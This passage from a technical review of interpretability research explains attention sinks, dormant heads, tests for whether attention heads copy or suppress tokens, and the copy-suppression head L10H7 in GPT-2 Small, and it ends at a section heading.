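Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, examined diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over many steps and attend to tokens in both directions. The sink in these models moves from step to step, often to a token that is still masked, but its value vector remains short. In LLaDA, the average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens. In Dream, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79.

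### Heads that switch on and off

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) reproduced the pattern in a one-layer transformer with a single head. They generated sequences from 64 characters. Each character depended only on the one before it, unless that was one of three "trigger" characters (t, e and the space), in which case it was a copy of the character before the trigger.

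The MLP learned the ordinary transitions and the head learned the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. Everywhere else it attended to the start marker, whose value vector had become the shortest in the sequence. When the head's output was set to zero, the model did worse than random guessing at copying, but its other predictions did not change. Guo and colleagues call such a head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

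They attribute the combination of high attention and short value vectors to a feedback loop in training. When the head's output would only worsen a prediction, training shifts attention towards a position that adds little. The larger weight on that position makes any unhelpful part of its value vector more harmful, so training shrinks the vector. This makes the position a better place to put attention. The developers of OLMo-7B published versions from throughout training, and these show the same pattern in layer 24 on a test sentence. The share of attention going to the first token and the full stop rose quickly to between 90 and 100%, and their value vectors became much shorter than those of other tokens.

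Models tend to form fewer sinks when they can turn a head down in another way. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which allows all the weights to be zero, the small model learned both tasks without forming a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form sinks for a class of tasks in which the model acts only on a trigger. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tested language models with gates that scale each head's output. Gates that responded to the current context largely removed sinks, with little change in perplexity, while gates that could not respond to it left sinks in place. These results are good evidence that sinks serve to turn heads off.

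### Limiting how far information spreads

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that switching off many heads through attention sinks limits over-mixing, in which vectors at different positions become so similar that the model can no longer tell the positions apart. This can happen over many layers and long texts because each attention layer averages vectors from different positions.

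They trace the paths by which a change in one token can reach another. At each layer, the change either stays where it is or passes to another position in proportion to the attention weight between them. To get an upper bound on its total effect, they multiply the weights along each path and add up the products. Attention on the first position takes weight away from the other paths, and no information from later tokens can travel through that position because it can attend only to itself.

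Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in several ways:

- In Gemma 7B, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. The change altered the vectors at other positions much more when they left out the start marker.
- They trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text but with different maximum lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths.
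- In the Llama 3.1 models, they counted heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.8. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

The training experiment is the most convincing because it varied text length while holding the amount of training data constant. The Llama comparison fits the prediction that larger models need stronger sinks, though those models differ in more than depth. The Gemma result is harder to interpret, since leaving out the marker may disturb the model in other ways. One of the small models was trained with a marker always at the start, and leaving it out reduced the share of sink heads from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Changes may spread through a model this damaged for reasons unrelated to what its sinks normally do.

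Over-mixing explains how a model can work well while a large share of its heads attend to a meaningless token. But it concerns the whole model, so it doesn't explain what a particular head does when it is active.

### The claim that sinks actively suppress information

In the accounts above, the sink is passive, and its value vector matters mainly because it is short. Cunningham and Cirone argue that the vector's direction also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value vector points slightly against those of later tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. They propose that this opposition cancels the "semantic drift" that builds up when a head gives small weights to many tokens whose vectors share a direction.

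Two of their results mentioned earlier also bear on this claim. Attention alone explains little of the first token's contribution (R² = 0.079), while relative length multiplied by cosine explains much more (R² = 0.725). Perplexity also rose when they shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30, measured on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. They reason that shrinking the vector should have made little difference if it were only a placeholder.

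The R² value is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from a regression across many heads and positions, whose outputs differ in size and direction. Within one head, a given start marker always has the same value vector, so doubling the attention on it doubles what it adds to the head's output. Attention is therefore unreliable for comparing first-token contributions across heads, but it still affects how much the first token adds to each head's output.

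#### The formula for output length

The main argument for active suppression concerns the length of a head's output. Let *a* be the attention weight on the sink and $\tilde v_1$ the sink's projected value vector. The other tokens share the remaining weight, 1 − *a*. Let $\hat w$ be the average of their projected value vectors, weighted by their shares. The head's output is then $a\tilde v_1 + (1-a)\hat w$.

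Cunningham and Cirone found that within a head the length of $\hat w$ and its inner product with $\tilde v_1$ stay roughly constant as *a* varies. Writing *s* for the length of $\tilde v_1$, κ for the length of $\hat w$ and γ for the inner product, they get

$$\|o\| \approx \sqrt{a^2 s^2 + 2a(1-a)\gamma + (1-a)^2\kappa^2}$$

Suppose κ = 1, *s* = 0.3 and the cosine is −0.2, so that γ = −0.06. With no attention on the sink, the output has length 1. The length falls to 0.49 at *a* = 0.5 and 0.33 at *a* = 0.7. It reaches its minimum of about 0.27 at *a* ≈ 0.88, where about 12% of the attention is still on other tokens, then rises to 0.30 at *a* = 1.

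Cunningham and Cirone saw this shape in a real head, with the minimum at a weight well below 1. They argue that a passive sink's output would keep shrinking until *a* = 1, and they attribute the earlier minimum to the opposing direction.

#### Whether the minimum requires opposition

Setting the derivative of the squared length to zero gives the location of the minimum:

$$a_{\min} = \frac{\kappa^2-\gamma}{\kappa^2-2\gamma+s^2}$$

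This is below 1 whenever γ is less than *s*². The inner product doesn't have to be negative. In the example *s*² is 0.09, so even a sink that points somewhat in the same direction as the other tokens produces a minimum before *a* = 1:

| Cosine between sink and other tokens | Inner product γ | Sink weight at the minimum | Shortest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.88 | 0.267 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.287 |
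| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.298 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.300 |

The row with cosine 0 shows why. Moving a little weight away from the sink shortens the sink's part of the output in direct proportion, while the small part added by the other tokens is at right angles to it and adds almost nothing to the total length. Cunningham and Cirone's appendix states an equivalent condition in terms of the cosine. An early minimum is therefore not evidence of opposition, although opposition does make the minimum lower and move it further from 1.

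Opposition also has a small effect in this example. Moving all the attention to the sink reduces the output's length from 1 to 0.30 because the sink's vector is short. Opposition lowers the shortest achievable length from 0.287 to 0.267. The effect could be larger in heads with stronger opposition. With a cosine of −1 and the same lengths, the two parts would cancel completely at a sink weight of about 0.77.

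The small model that Guo and colleagues analysed shows that opposition is compatible with a passive sink. Let *z* be the sink's attention score, with *M* other tokens all scoring 0, and let *S* be the sum of the other tokens' value vectors. In a simplified version of the model, with the token counts held fixed, the loss is lowest when the sink's value vector is $c\mathbf{1} - e^{-z}S$, where **1** has a 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The head then writes

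$$\frac{e^{z}(c\mathbf{1}-e^{-z}S)+S}{e^{z}+M} = \frac{c\,e^{z}}{e^{z}+M}\,\mathbf{1}$$

The vector *S* has cancelled out. The head adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The sink's vector points partly against the others, as Cunningham and Cirone observed, but the head has no effect. On this view, "active suppression" means that the sink cancels the head's own leftover output, not that the head removes information that other components wrote to the residual stream.

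Cunningham and Cirone also plotted the directions of head outputs. Short outputs fell inside a cone containing 90% of the other tokens' value vectors when the sink's vector was set to zero, and outside it when the sink was present. The first result is nearly guaranteed, because an average of vectors from a narrow cone usually stays in the cone. The plot confirms that the sink changes the direction of short outputs, but not that the model benefits from the change.

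### Whether the model relies on the sink as a constant

The rise in perplexity shows that the model uses the sink's value vector, but we don't yet know how. There are at least two possibilities. The vector may cancel drift, as Cunningham and Cirone propose, or later layers may simply have adapted to its presence.

The second possibility arises because the first position can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends on the first token alone. If every text begins with the same start marker, each head has one fixed projected value vector for it. A head that gives the marker a weight near 1 almost everywhere adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream at every position. Later components were trained with that constant present, so removing it could impair them even if the constant cancelled nothing. Zero ablation has the same weakness because it also removes the constant.

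Several results make this plausible. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun and colleagues argue that models use sinks to add constants, or bias terms, to the output of attention. Sink tokens often have a few extremely large values in the residual stream, which attract the attention. When they trained a GPT-2 model with explicit bias terms in its attention layers, these values disappeared and performance stayed the same. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related test in which setting the large values to zero severely damaged a model, but setting them to their averages did little harm. These experiments changed values in the stream rather than the sink's value vectors, so they support the constant explanation only indirectly.

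*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also describes what sinks write as a shared bias, in models that handle text, sound and video. Fesser and colleagues intervened on the value vectors of sinks in image models and found two groups. The first group had short value vectors, and replacing these with zero changed little. The second group had value vectors of ordinary length and wrote nearly the same thing at every position. Removing what this group wrote changed the model's final representations. Replacing its value vectors with those of other sinks had much less effect than using those of ordinary tokens, so the model apparently relied on something that sinks have in common.

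An experiment on Llama could separate the two explanations by replacing what the first token adds in each head with its average over many positions and texts. This would keep the constant but remove any adjustment to the current position. If perplexity returned to normal, the constant would be enough. Reversing the part of the first token's vector that opposes the other tokens, while keeping the vector's length, would test whether the direction matters. Cunningham and Cirone only shrank the vector, which changes the constant and the cancellation together. Both explanations could be true, since a constant vector can point against the other tokens. Their intervention shows that a short value vector can matter to a model, but it doesn't show that the vector matters because it suppresses information.

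### Telling a dormant head from an active one

High attention to a sink suggests that a head is dormant, but the head's output is better evidence. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares 12 scores based on attention weights, value vectors or head outputs, and tests each score by intervening on the heads it selects. On average, more than 12% of heads were inactive in the models tested. An earlier definition based on attention weights missed 7% of the inactive heads, and scores based on output worked more consistently across models.

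Measuring a head's output also reveals sinks that contribute to it. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Such a head may look dormant in a plot of its attention while adding a large vector at those positions. A head may also spread its attention over several sinks, so that none stands out. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) recommends identifying sinks by high attention combined with short value vectors. It notes that the first token can still receive a substantial share of attention in DeepSeek-V4, even though that model has a built-in sink parameter to absorb the surplus.

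These measurements should cover individual positions, because an average can hide rare activity. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the start marker almost everywhere. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head switches sharply to it. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest. On a text with few apostrophes, this head's average attention and average output would both make it look inactive.

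Some heads attend mostly to the first token only on certain types of text. Guo and colleagues found that L16H25 in Llama 2-7B does this on Wikipedia articles but spreads its attention over other tokens on code from GitHub. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's loss rose considerably on the code and hardly changed on the articles. This shows that the head matters for code, but it doesn't show what the head does there.

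A researcher who tested L16H25 only on Wikipedia would find that it attends mostly to the first token and that removing it has almost no effect. These findings would be correct for those texts but would not show that the head is useless. To look for a hidden function, one can run the head on varied material, including code, lists and other languages, and record where its attention moves away from the first token or its output has an unusually large norm. One can then test what the head writes at those positions and what effect removing it has there.

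## Testing whether a head copies or suppresses the attended token

To find out whether a head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to, a researcher has to compare the head's output with the unembedding, or change the output and measure the logits.

Wang and colleagues did both in GPT-2 Small, using the IOI sentences that the model should complete with "Mary" rather than the repeated name "John".

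### Patching the path to the logits

Path patching first separated the name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) from the negative name movers (L10H7 and L11H10). Replacing a name mover's output with its output on a sentence with random names sharply lowered the logit difference, while doing the same to a negative name mover sharply raised it.

The direction of the change does not yet show whether a head copies, because a head can affect the difference through either name:

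| Name the head attends to | What it does to that name's logit | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | raises it | rises |
| "Mary" | lowers it | falls |
| "John" | raises it | falls |
| "John" | lowers it | rises |

A head that suppresses "John" gives the same patching result as one that copies "Mary". L9H7, a minor head in the IOI circuit, may be an example of such a suppressing head. Wang and colleagues' appendix describes it as attending to the second "John" and writing negatively, but their main text seems to describe it as copying that name.

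The choice of metric also affects whether an experiment finds negative heads. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then replaced one head's output with its output on the original sentence and recomputed everything after it. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Both negative name movers were detected when the metric was logit difference, but only one was when it was the probability of "Mary". A likely reason is that the changed sentence already makes "Mary" improbable, so a head that lowers its probability further can do so only slightly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes more generally that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40,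 depending on the starting probability.

With either metric, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

Ablating heads one at a time can also hide a negative head. Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside their proposed circuit with its average, and the resulting model had a logit difference of about 3.1. Removing both negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, raised it to 4.07, but removing only L10H7 gave 3.27 and removing only L11H10 gave 3.13. L11H10 apparently takes over much of the suppression when L10H7 is missing.

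### Plotting attention against output

For the second test, Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct logit attribution for a name, which is the dot product of the head's output with the name's unembedding vector. They plotted this against the head's attention to the name, separately for the correct name and the repeated name. For the repeated name, they summed the attention weights on both occurrences. The correlation for the name movers was above 0.81 over 500 sentences.

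The dot product is a sum over the attended positions, and each term is proportional to that position's attention weight. Suppose only the positions holding the name contribute noticeably, and each would contribute about *c* logits if it received all the attention. The points then lie near a line through the origin with slope *c*. The slope is positive for a copying head and negative for a suppressing head, and its size is the number of logits the head would add or remove if all its attention were on the name. If the points scatter widely, either *c* varies between names and sentences or other positions contribute too.

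A raw dot product also includes anything the head adds equally to every logit. Subtracting the head's average effect over the vocabulary removes this part.

The plot links the sign to the attended token, which patching alone could not do. But it covers only the texts in the sample and the amounts of attention that occur in them.

### The copy score

Wang and colleagues' third test asks what a head would write if it gave a name all its attention. They computed a copy score as follows:

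1. Run the model on a text and take the residual stream vector at a name, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply the vector by the head's OV matrix, $W_V W_O$.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to get one score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.
5. Repeat this for 1,000 samples. The copy score is the share in which the name makes the top five.

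All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. To test for suppression, Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation with the OV matrix multiplied by −1. This reverses the order of the head's effects, so the top five are now the tokens whose logits the head lowers most. The negative name movers scored 98%, and an average head scored 12%.

A head with random effects would have a 0.01% chance of putting a token in one of the five places that count, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Even the average head scores far above that, so a score of 15% is not evidence of a specialised copying head. The averages for other heads are a better baseline than chance.

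The score depends on rank, so it doesn't measure the size of the head's output. A head that multiplies everything it reads by 0.02 could get a perfect score and still have no noticeable effect on the prediction. The score also leaves out attention, so a head that never attends to names can still score highly. It is informative about a head only together with evidence that the head attends to names and that its output is large enough to affect the prediction.

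A head that scores low for both copying and suppression may still have a consistent effect on the logits, such as writing a related token. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) tests for this by changing the target token. After the number "3", for example, a head earns a point if "4" is among its top five tokens. Researchers don't always test a head's output, however. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the copy score for heads that copy names, but its scores for previous-token and duplicate-token heads measure only attention.

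### Why the patterns look alike

Zhang and Nanda confirmed that the name movers attend strongly to the correct name, with an average weight of 0.58 on their own 500 sentences. Wang and colleagues report that the negative name movers share all the properties of the name movers, except that their output has the opposite sign. A search for heads that attend from the last position to the correct name would therefore return both groups.

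The OV circuit determines whether a head copies or suppresses the token it attends to, so plotting attention patterns for more examples would not distinguish the two. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the projected value vector doesn't help either, and neither do the head's contribution weights, because both measures stay the same when all of the head's projected value vectors change sign.

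L10H7 attends to a token largely because earlier layers already predict it. When the name movers promote "Mary", L10H7 therefore attends to "Mary" too, which is another reason their attention patterns look alike. The more confidently the model predicts a name, the more L10H7's pattern looks like that of a head that helps predict it.

### The eigenvalue score

The copy score uses a chosen set of tokens. Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number for a head's whole OV circuit. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, they multiplied the circuit out from one end of the model to the other:

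$$M = W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. $M$ has one row for each token the head might attend to and one column for each token whose logit might change. Each diagonal entry is the effect of attending to a token on that token's own logit.

An eigenvector of *M* is a weighted combination of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue λ is that multiple. If λ is positive, attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. It might consist of all plural words, for instance, or of male words with positive weights and female words with negative ones. The score is

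$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The eigenvalue score is 1 if all of a matrix's eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so its score is near 0. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model were copying heads, which matched what they found by inspecting the weights.

For a vocabulary of 50,000, *M* has about 2.5 billion entries, but finding its eigenvalues doesn't require computing the full matrix. Its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of $W_O W_U W_E W_V$, a $d \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the head dimension (64 in GPT-2 Small).

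The score can also identify negative heads. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studies small models that learn to continue sequences of vectors, where each new term is produced by applying a fixed linear rule and adding a constant. The OV circuits of the second-layer heads looked like the negative identity matrix, and the eigenvalue score confirmed that these heads copy negatively.

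#### Where the score misleads

Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them. This can happen if the eigenvectors are not at right angles. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and the matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&-3\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets the maximum score of 1. The second row gives the effect of attending to B, which raises the logit of A by 2 and lowers the logit of B by 1. This makes B about 20 times less probable relative to A. The head raises the logit of A relative to B whichever of the two tokens it attends to.

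The score can also misrepresent a head's effect on most tokens. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so a few large entries can outweigh many small ones. Suppose a head affects each of 100 tokens separately, raising the logits of 10 of them by 20 each and lowering the other 90 by 1 each. Its score is (200 − 90) / (200 + 90) ≈ 0.38, which suggests copying, even though the head suppresses 90 of the 100 tokens. If the task involves names, a test on names is more relevant than an average over the vocabulary.

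Some heads both copy and suppress. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a one-layer, two-head model on a symbolic version of IOI with six names, which it solved perfectly. The first head's output is close to the sum of the right and wrong names' vectors, and the second head's is close to the right name's vector minus the wrong one's, so adding the two outputs roughly cancels the wrong name. Half of the second head's OV eigenvalues are positive, and the other half are complex numbers with negative real parts. These partly offset each other in the score, so a value near 0 could mean that a head does little copying or suppression, or that it does both.

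Even a clearly positive or negative result has more than one interpretation. Elhage and colleagues describe heads in somewhat larger models that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words without copying the words themselves. They also mention heads that have large negative eigenvalues and attend mainly to the current token. Such a head may be deleting old information from the residual stream rather than suppressing a prediction.

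Elhage and colleagues considered other definitions, such as looking at the diagonal or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. They kept the eigenvalue score as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. The diagonal is safer for questions about particular tokens because an average easily hides exceptions.

### The effective embedding

Both scores need a vector to represent the attended token. The token's embedding is a reasonable choice in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model, where the head reads that vector along with information about position, but a poor one for heads in later layers of GPT-2 Small.

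GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. If a token's embedding went straight to the output, the model would tend to predict the same token again, which is rarely the right continuation. The first MLP layer transforms the embedding early in the model. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out this layer reversed the sign of the IOI logit difference, while knocking out any other single MLP layer had little effect.

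In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested how much the rest of the model depends on the original embedding. They subtracted it from the residual stream just after the first MLP and measured the loss on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 web documents. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore represent each token by the output of the first MLP, computed with the first attention layer ablated so that no other token can influence it. They call this the effective embedding. Wang and colleagues' copy score uses the whole residual stream at the same point, including the original embedding and whatever the first layer's heads have added.

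Effective embeddings let a researcher extend the suppression test from names to the whole vocabulary. For every token, McDougall and colleagues computed the logits that L10H7 would add if it attended only to that token. In 84.70% of cases, the token itself was among the 10 whose logits the head lowered most, and in 98.86% it was in the lowest 5% of the vocabulary. L10H7 therefore does not suppress only names or act as a suppressor only in IOI.

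This calculation treats the attended position as if it held only one token, so McDougall and colleagues also checked it on real text. Among pairs of positions where L10H7 gave the earlier one more than 10% of its attention, the attended token was among the 10 most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. The calculation from the weights alone gave a slightly higher figure, but the two are close enough to trust the weights on whether this head copies or suppresses.

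The effective embedding worked less well for predicting L10H7's attention. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the key input along the attended token's effective embedding, the head's attention to important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. By layer 10, the vector at a position evidently holds other information that the head uses. This experiment tested the QK circuit, so it doesn't undermine the suppression result, but it is a reason to repeat any weight-based test on real text.

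### Normalisation and later heads

GPT-2 Small normalises the residual stream before the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by a measure of their spread, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. A dot product between a head's raw output and the unembedding omits these steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dot products are not properly scaled, but report that more complicated approximations gave similar plots and correlations.

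The final normalisation's learned factors can affect the sign of the result because they change how much each coordinate counts, so one should multiply them into the unembedding first. The remaining division is by a positive number, so it can't turn copying into suppression, but it can make the same output change the logits more in one text than in another. A head can also change the divisor by writing a long vector, which shrinks every other component's contribution to the logits even if the vector points towards no particular token. Path patching captures this effect because it recomputes the normalisation, while a projection onto the unembedding misses it.

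None of the tests for copying or suppression measures a head's effect through later heads. This matters little for L10H7, because McDougall and colleagues found that most of its effect on the loss comes through the direct path to the logits. Up to half of the rest goes through L11H10. Some other heads act almost entirely through indirect paths. Wang and colleagues identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that change the answer by changing the name movers' queries, and therefore where they attend. None of the four is among the heads with a large direct effect on the logits, and a copy score would be of little use for identifying their function.

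## Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small: head L10H7

L10H7 lowers the logit of nearly any token it attends to, which works against the right answer on IOI sentences. Training keeps what improves predictions overall, so the head is presumably useful on other texts. McDougall and colleagues looked for that use in OpenWebText, an open-source copy of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. They found that L10H7 mostly stops the model from repeating a word already in the text, and they named this copy suppression.

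Their main example is the saying "All's fair in love and war". At the word "and", three things happen:

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love" as the next token, copying it from earlier in the sentence.
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

In this account, the head makes "war" more probable only indirectly. It suppresses "love", and the softmax redistributes the lost probability to other tokens, including "war". *All's Fair in Love and Love* (McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, 2023), a blog post that accompanied the study, reports that the model continues with "love and love" when the researchers ablate L10H7.

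The same thing happens in ordinary web text. In each of these cases L10H7 lowered the loss by suppressing a wrong repetition:

| End of the text so far | Repetition that L10H7 suppresses | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" | "Adobe" | "passwords" |
| "tourist area in Beijing. A university in" | "Beijing" | "Northeastern" |
| "successfully stopped cocaine and" | "cocaine" | "alcohol" |

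### Where L10H7 helps most

The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. McDougall and colleagues measured an average loss of about 3.03 for GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText. Ablating L10H7's direct path to the logits raised the loss by 0.0102, and ablating all its indirect paths raised it by 0.0016, so the researchers concentrated on the direct path.

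An increase of 0.01 is small, but it isn't spread evenly. The 5% of completions on which L10H7 had the greatest effect accounted for half of the head's total benefit. McDougall and colleagues took a sample of these completions and counted one as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

- Just before L10H7, the model's ten most confident predictions included a token that had already appeared in the text.
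- That token was one of the two to which L10H7 attended most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Checking the first condition requires a prediction from the middle of the model. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. This gives roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there.

Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three conditions. The first is easy to meet because a long text contains many common words, and some of them are usually among the ten most likely continuations. The other two are much harder to meet by chance, because only two tokens in the text count as most attended and only ten in a vocabulary of about 50,000 count as most suppressed. The test is therefore good evidence about the cases it covers, but it leaves out the completions that supply the other half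 of the head's benefit and, by design, those on which L10H7 makes the prediction worse.

### Related words, and words that escape

The OV results from the previous section support the third step. In the weights, the attended token is among the ten tokens that L10H7 suppresses most for 84.70% of the vocabulary. In real text, this holds for 78.24% of strongly attended pairs.

McDougall and colleagues found that in 42.00% of pairs the attended token was among the ten, but L10H7 lowered another token's logit even more. In 90% of those cases, the other token was closely related to the attended one. They counted two tokens as related if they differed only in capitals ("pier" and "Pier"), in a leading space, or in number ("device" and "devices"), or if they shared a root ("drive" and "driving"). A fifth rule covers words that GPT-2 tokenises inconsistently. For example, GPT-2 has a single token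 for "Berkeley" with a space before it, but splits the word into "Ber" and "keley" without one. L10H7 can attend to "keley" and suppress "Berkeley".

If the 42.00% refers to the same pairs as the 78.24%, the attended token was the most suppressed token in about 36% of pairs, and either it or a related token was in about 74%. The head is therefore better described as suppressing the word it attends to, in any of its forms, than as suppressing the token it attends to.

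This often affects the prediction. In a passage about "America's private prisons" that later reaches "the biggest private", L10H7 attends to "prisons" and suppresses "prison". In a recipe that begins "Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully", it attends to "Wrap" and suppresses "wrapping". The next word in the recipe is "sealing".

McDougall and colleagues conclude that similarity between unembedding vectors only partly explains why the head suppresses a relative of the attended token more than the token itself in these cases, and they suggest the name "semantic copy suppression" for this behavior. If the unembedding vectors for "prison" and "prisons" point in nearly the same direction, any output that lowers one logit lowers the other too. But the average cosine between the attended token and its more suppressed relative was only 0.520. For vectors of equal length, an output pointing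 directly opposite the attended token's unembedding vector would lower the relative's logit by about half as much as the attended token's, but here the relative's logit fell more.

L10H7 mostly does not suppress function words. The tokens it suppresses least when it attends to them include "of", "that", "their", "most", "the", "in" and "to". A random sample from a wider set of 3,724 tokens that it fails to suppress contained words like "plainly", "utterly", "entire" and "Before", and few nouns. High attention to "of" is therefore weak evidence that the head is lowering the logit of "of", and a researcher should check the output at that position.

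### Whether the prediction determines the attention

The second step is a claim about the QK circuit. If L10H7 attends to whatever the model is predicting, then a residual stream that predicts "love" should produce a query that matches the key of "love" better than any other key.

McDougall and colleagues tested this on the weights. To represent a prediction of token *u*, they used its unembedding vector $W_U[u]$, since that is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of *u*. To represent a token *t* in the text, they used its effective embedding $e_t$, the output of the first MLP for that token alone. The attention score for the pair, up to a constant, is

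$$S_{ut} = W_U[u]^{\top}\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, e_t^{\top}$$

For each predicted token *u* they ranked all tokens *t* in the vocabulary by this score. In 95.72% of cases, *u* itself came first.

A head that attends from a word to earlier copies of the same word might also score well on this test, without responding to predictions at all. Such a head would match similar vectors in the query and key, and in GPT-2 Small the unembedding vector for "love" is also its embedding. To check, the researchers replaced the unembedding vectors in the query with vectors that represent the current token. If L10H7 only matched similar tokens, its scores should have improved.

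It made them worse. McDougall and colleagues report the median rank of the matching token for L10H7 and for L3H0, a head that does attend to earlier copies of the current token:

| What the query represents | Median rank, L10H7 | Median rank, L3H0 |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted token (unembedding vector) | 1 | about 1,900 |
| The current token (embedding vectors) | about 65 to 79 | 2 |

The two heads show opposite preferences, which rules out plain matching as the explanation of the 95.72%. L10H7 still has some tendency to match, since rank 79 out of about 50,000 is far better than chance. For the name movers, the best median rank under any combination of query and key was 561, so their attention to names evidently depends on something other than a match between two tokens.

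The test does not establish whether L10H7 uses the unembedding direction on real text. It shows what would happen if the query contained only a prediction and the key only a token, but by layer 10 a residual stream vector contains much more.

### An ablation that spares copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues devised copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) to measure how much of L10H7's effect copy suppression explains. CSPA removes everything from the head's output except what a copy-suppressing head would write, whereas an ordinary ablation removes the whole output. If the model's predictions don't change, the deleted part didn't affect them.

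At a position *D*, where the model predicts the next token, CSPA works as follows:

1. Write the output of L10H7 as a sum of weighted projected value vectors, $a_{DS}\,\tilde v_S$, with one term for each position *S* that it can attend to.
2. Use the logit lens on the stream just before L10H7 to see how probable each token in the text is as the next token.
3. Keep the terms for the 5% of positions whose tokens are the most probable, and replace all other terms by their averages. This is the QK part of the ablation.
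4. Reduce each remaining term to its component along the unembedding vector of its own token, and keep that component only if it lowers the token's logit. This is the OV part.

Writing $u_S$ for the unembedding vector of the token at *S*, the component that survives step 4 is

$$\min\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle a_{DS}\tilde v_S,\, u_S\rangle}{\|u_S\|^2}\right) u_S$$

In the "love and" example, step 3 keeps the term for "love" because "love" is a likely next token. Step 4 then reduces the term from a vector with 768 coordinates to a single number, the amount by which it points away from "love". CSPA would delete any effect the term had through other directions, such as raising the logit of "war" or lowering that of "hate".

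The researchers measured the damage with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. If π is the original distribution and π′ the one after an ablation,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_w \pi(w)\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi'(w)}$$

It is 0 when the two are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText, once for CSPA and once for an ordinary mean ablation of L10H7's direct effect, and defined

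$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{MA}}}$$

A value of 100% would mean that CSPA left the predictions untouched, and 0% that it did as much damage as removing the head's whole direct effect. Because steps 3 and 4 are independent, each can also run without the other:

| Ablation | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| QK part only | 95.2% |
| OV part only | 81.1% |
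| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% |

Most of the shortfall comes from the OV part, so L10H7 writes something useful outside the single direction that CSPA allows for each token. Suppression of related word forms is a likely candidate, since a vector that suppresses "prison" more than any other token loses part of its effect when CSPA keeps only its component along the "prisons" direction.

CSPA also did better where L10H7 mattered more. The researchers sorted all completions into a hundred groups by how much the mean ablation changed the prediction. In the group with the largest changes, CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect.

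### How much the 76.9% establishes

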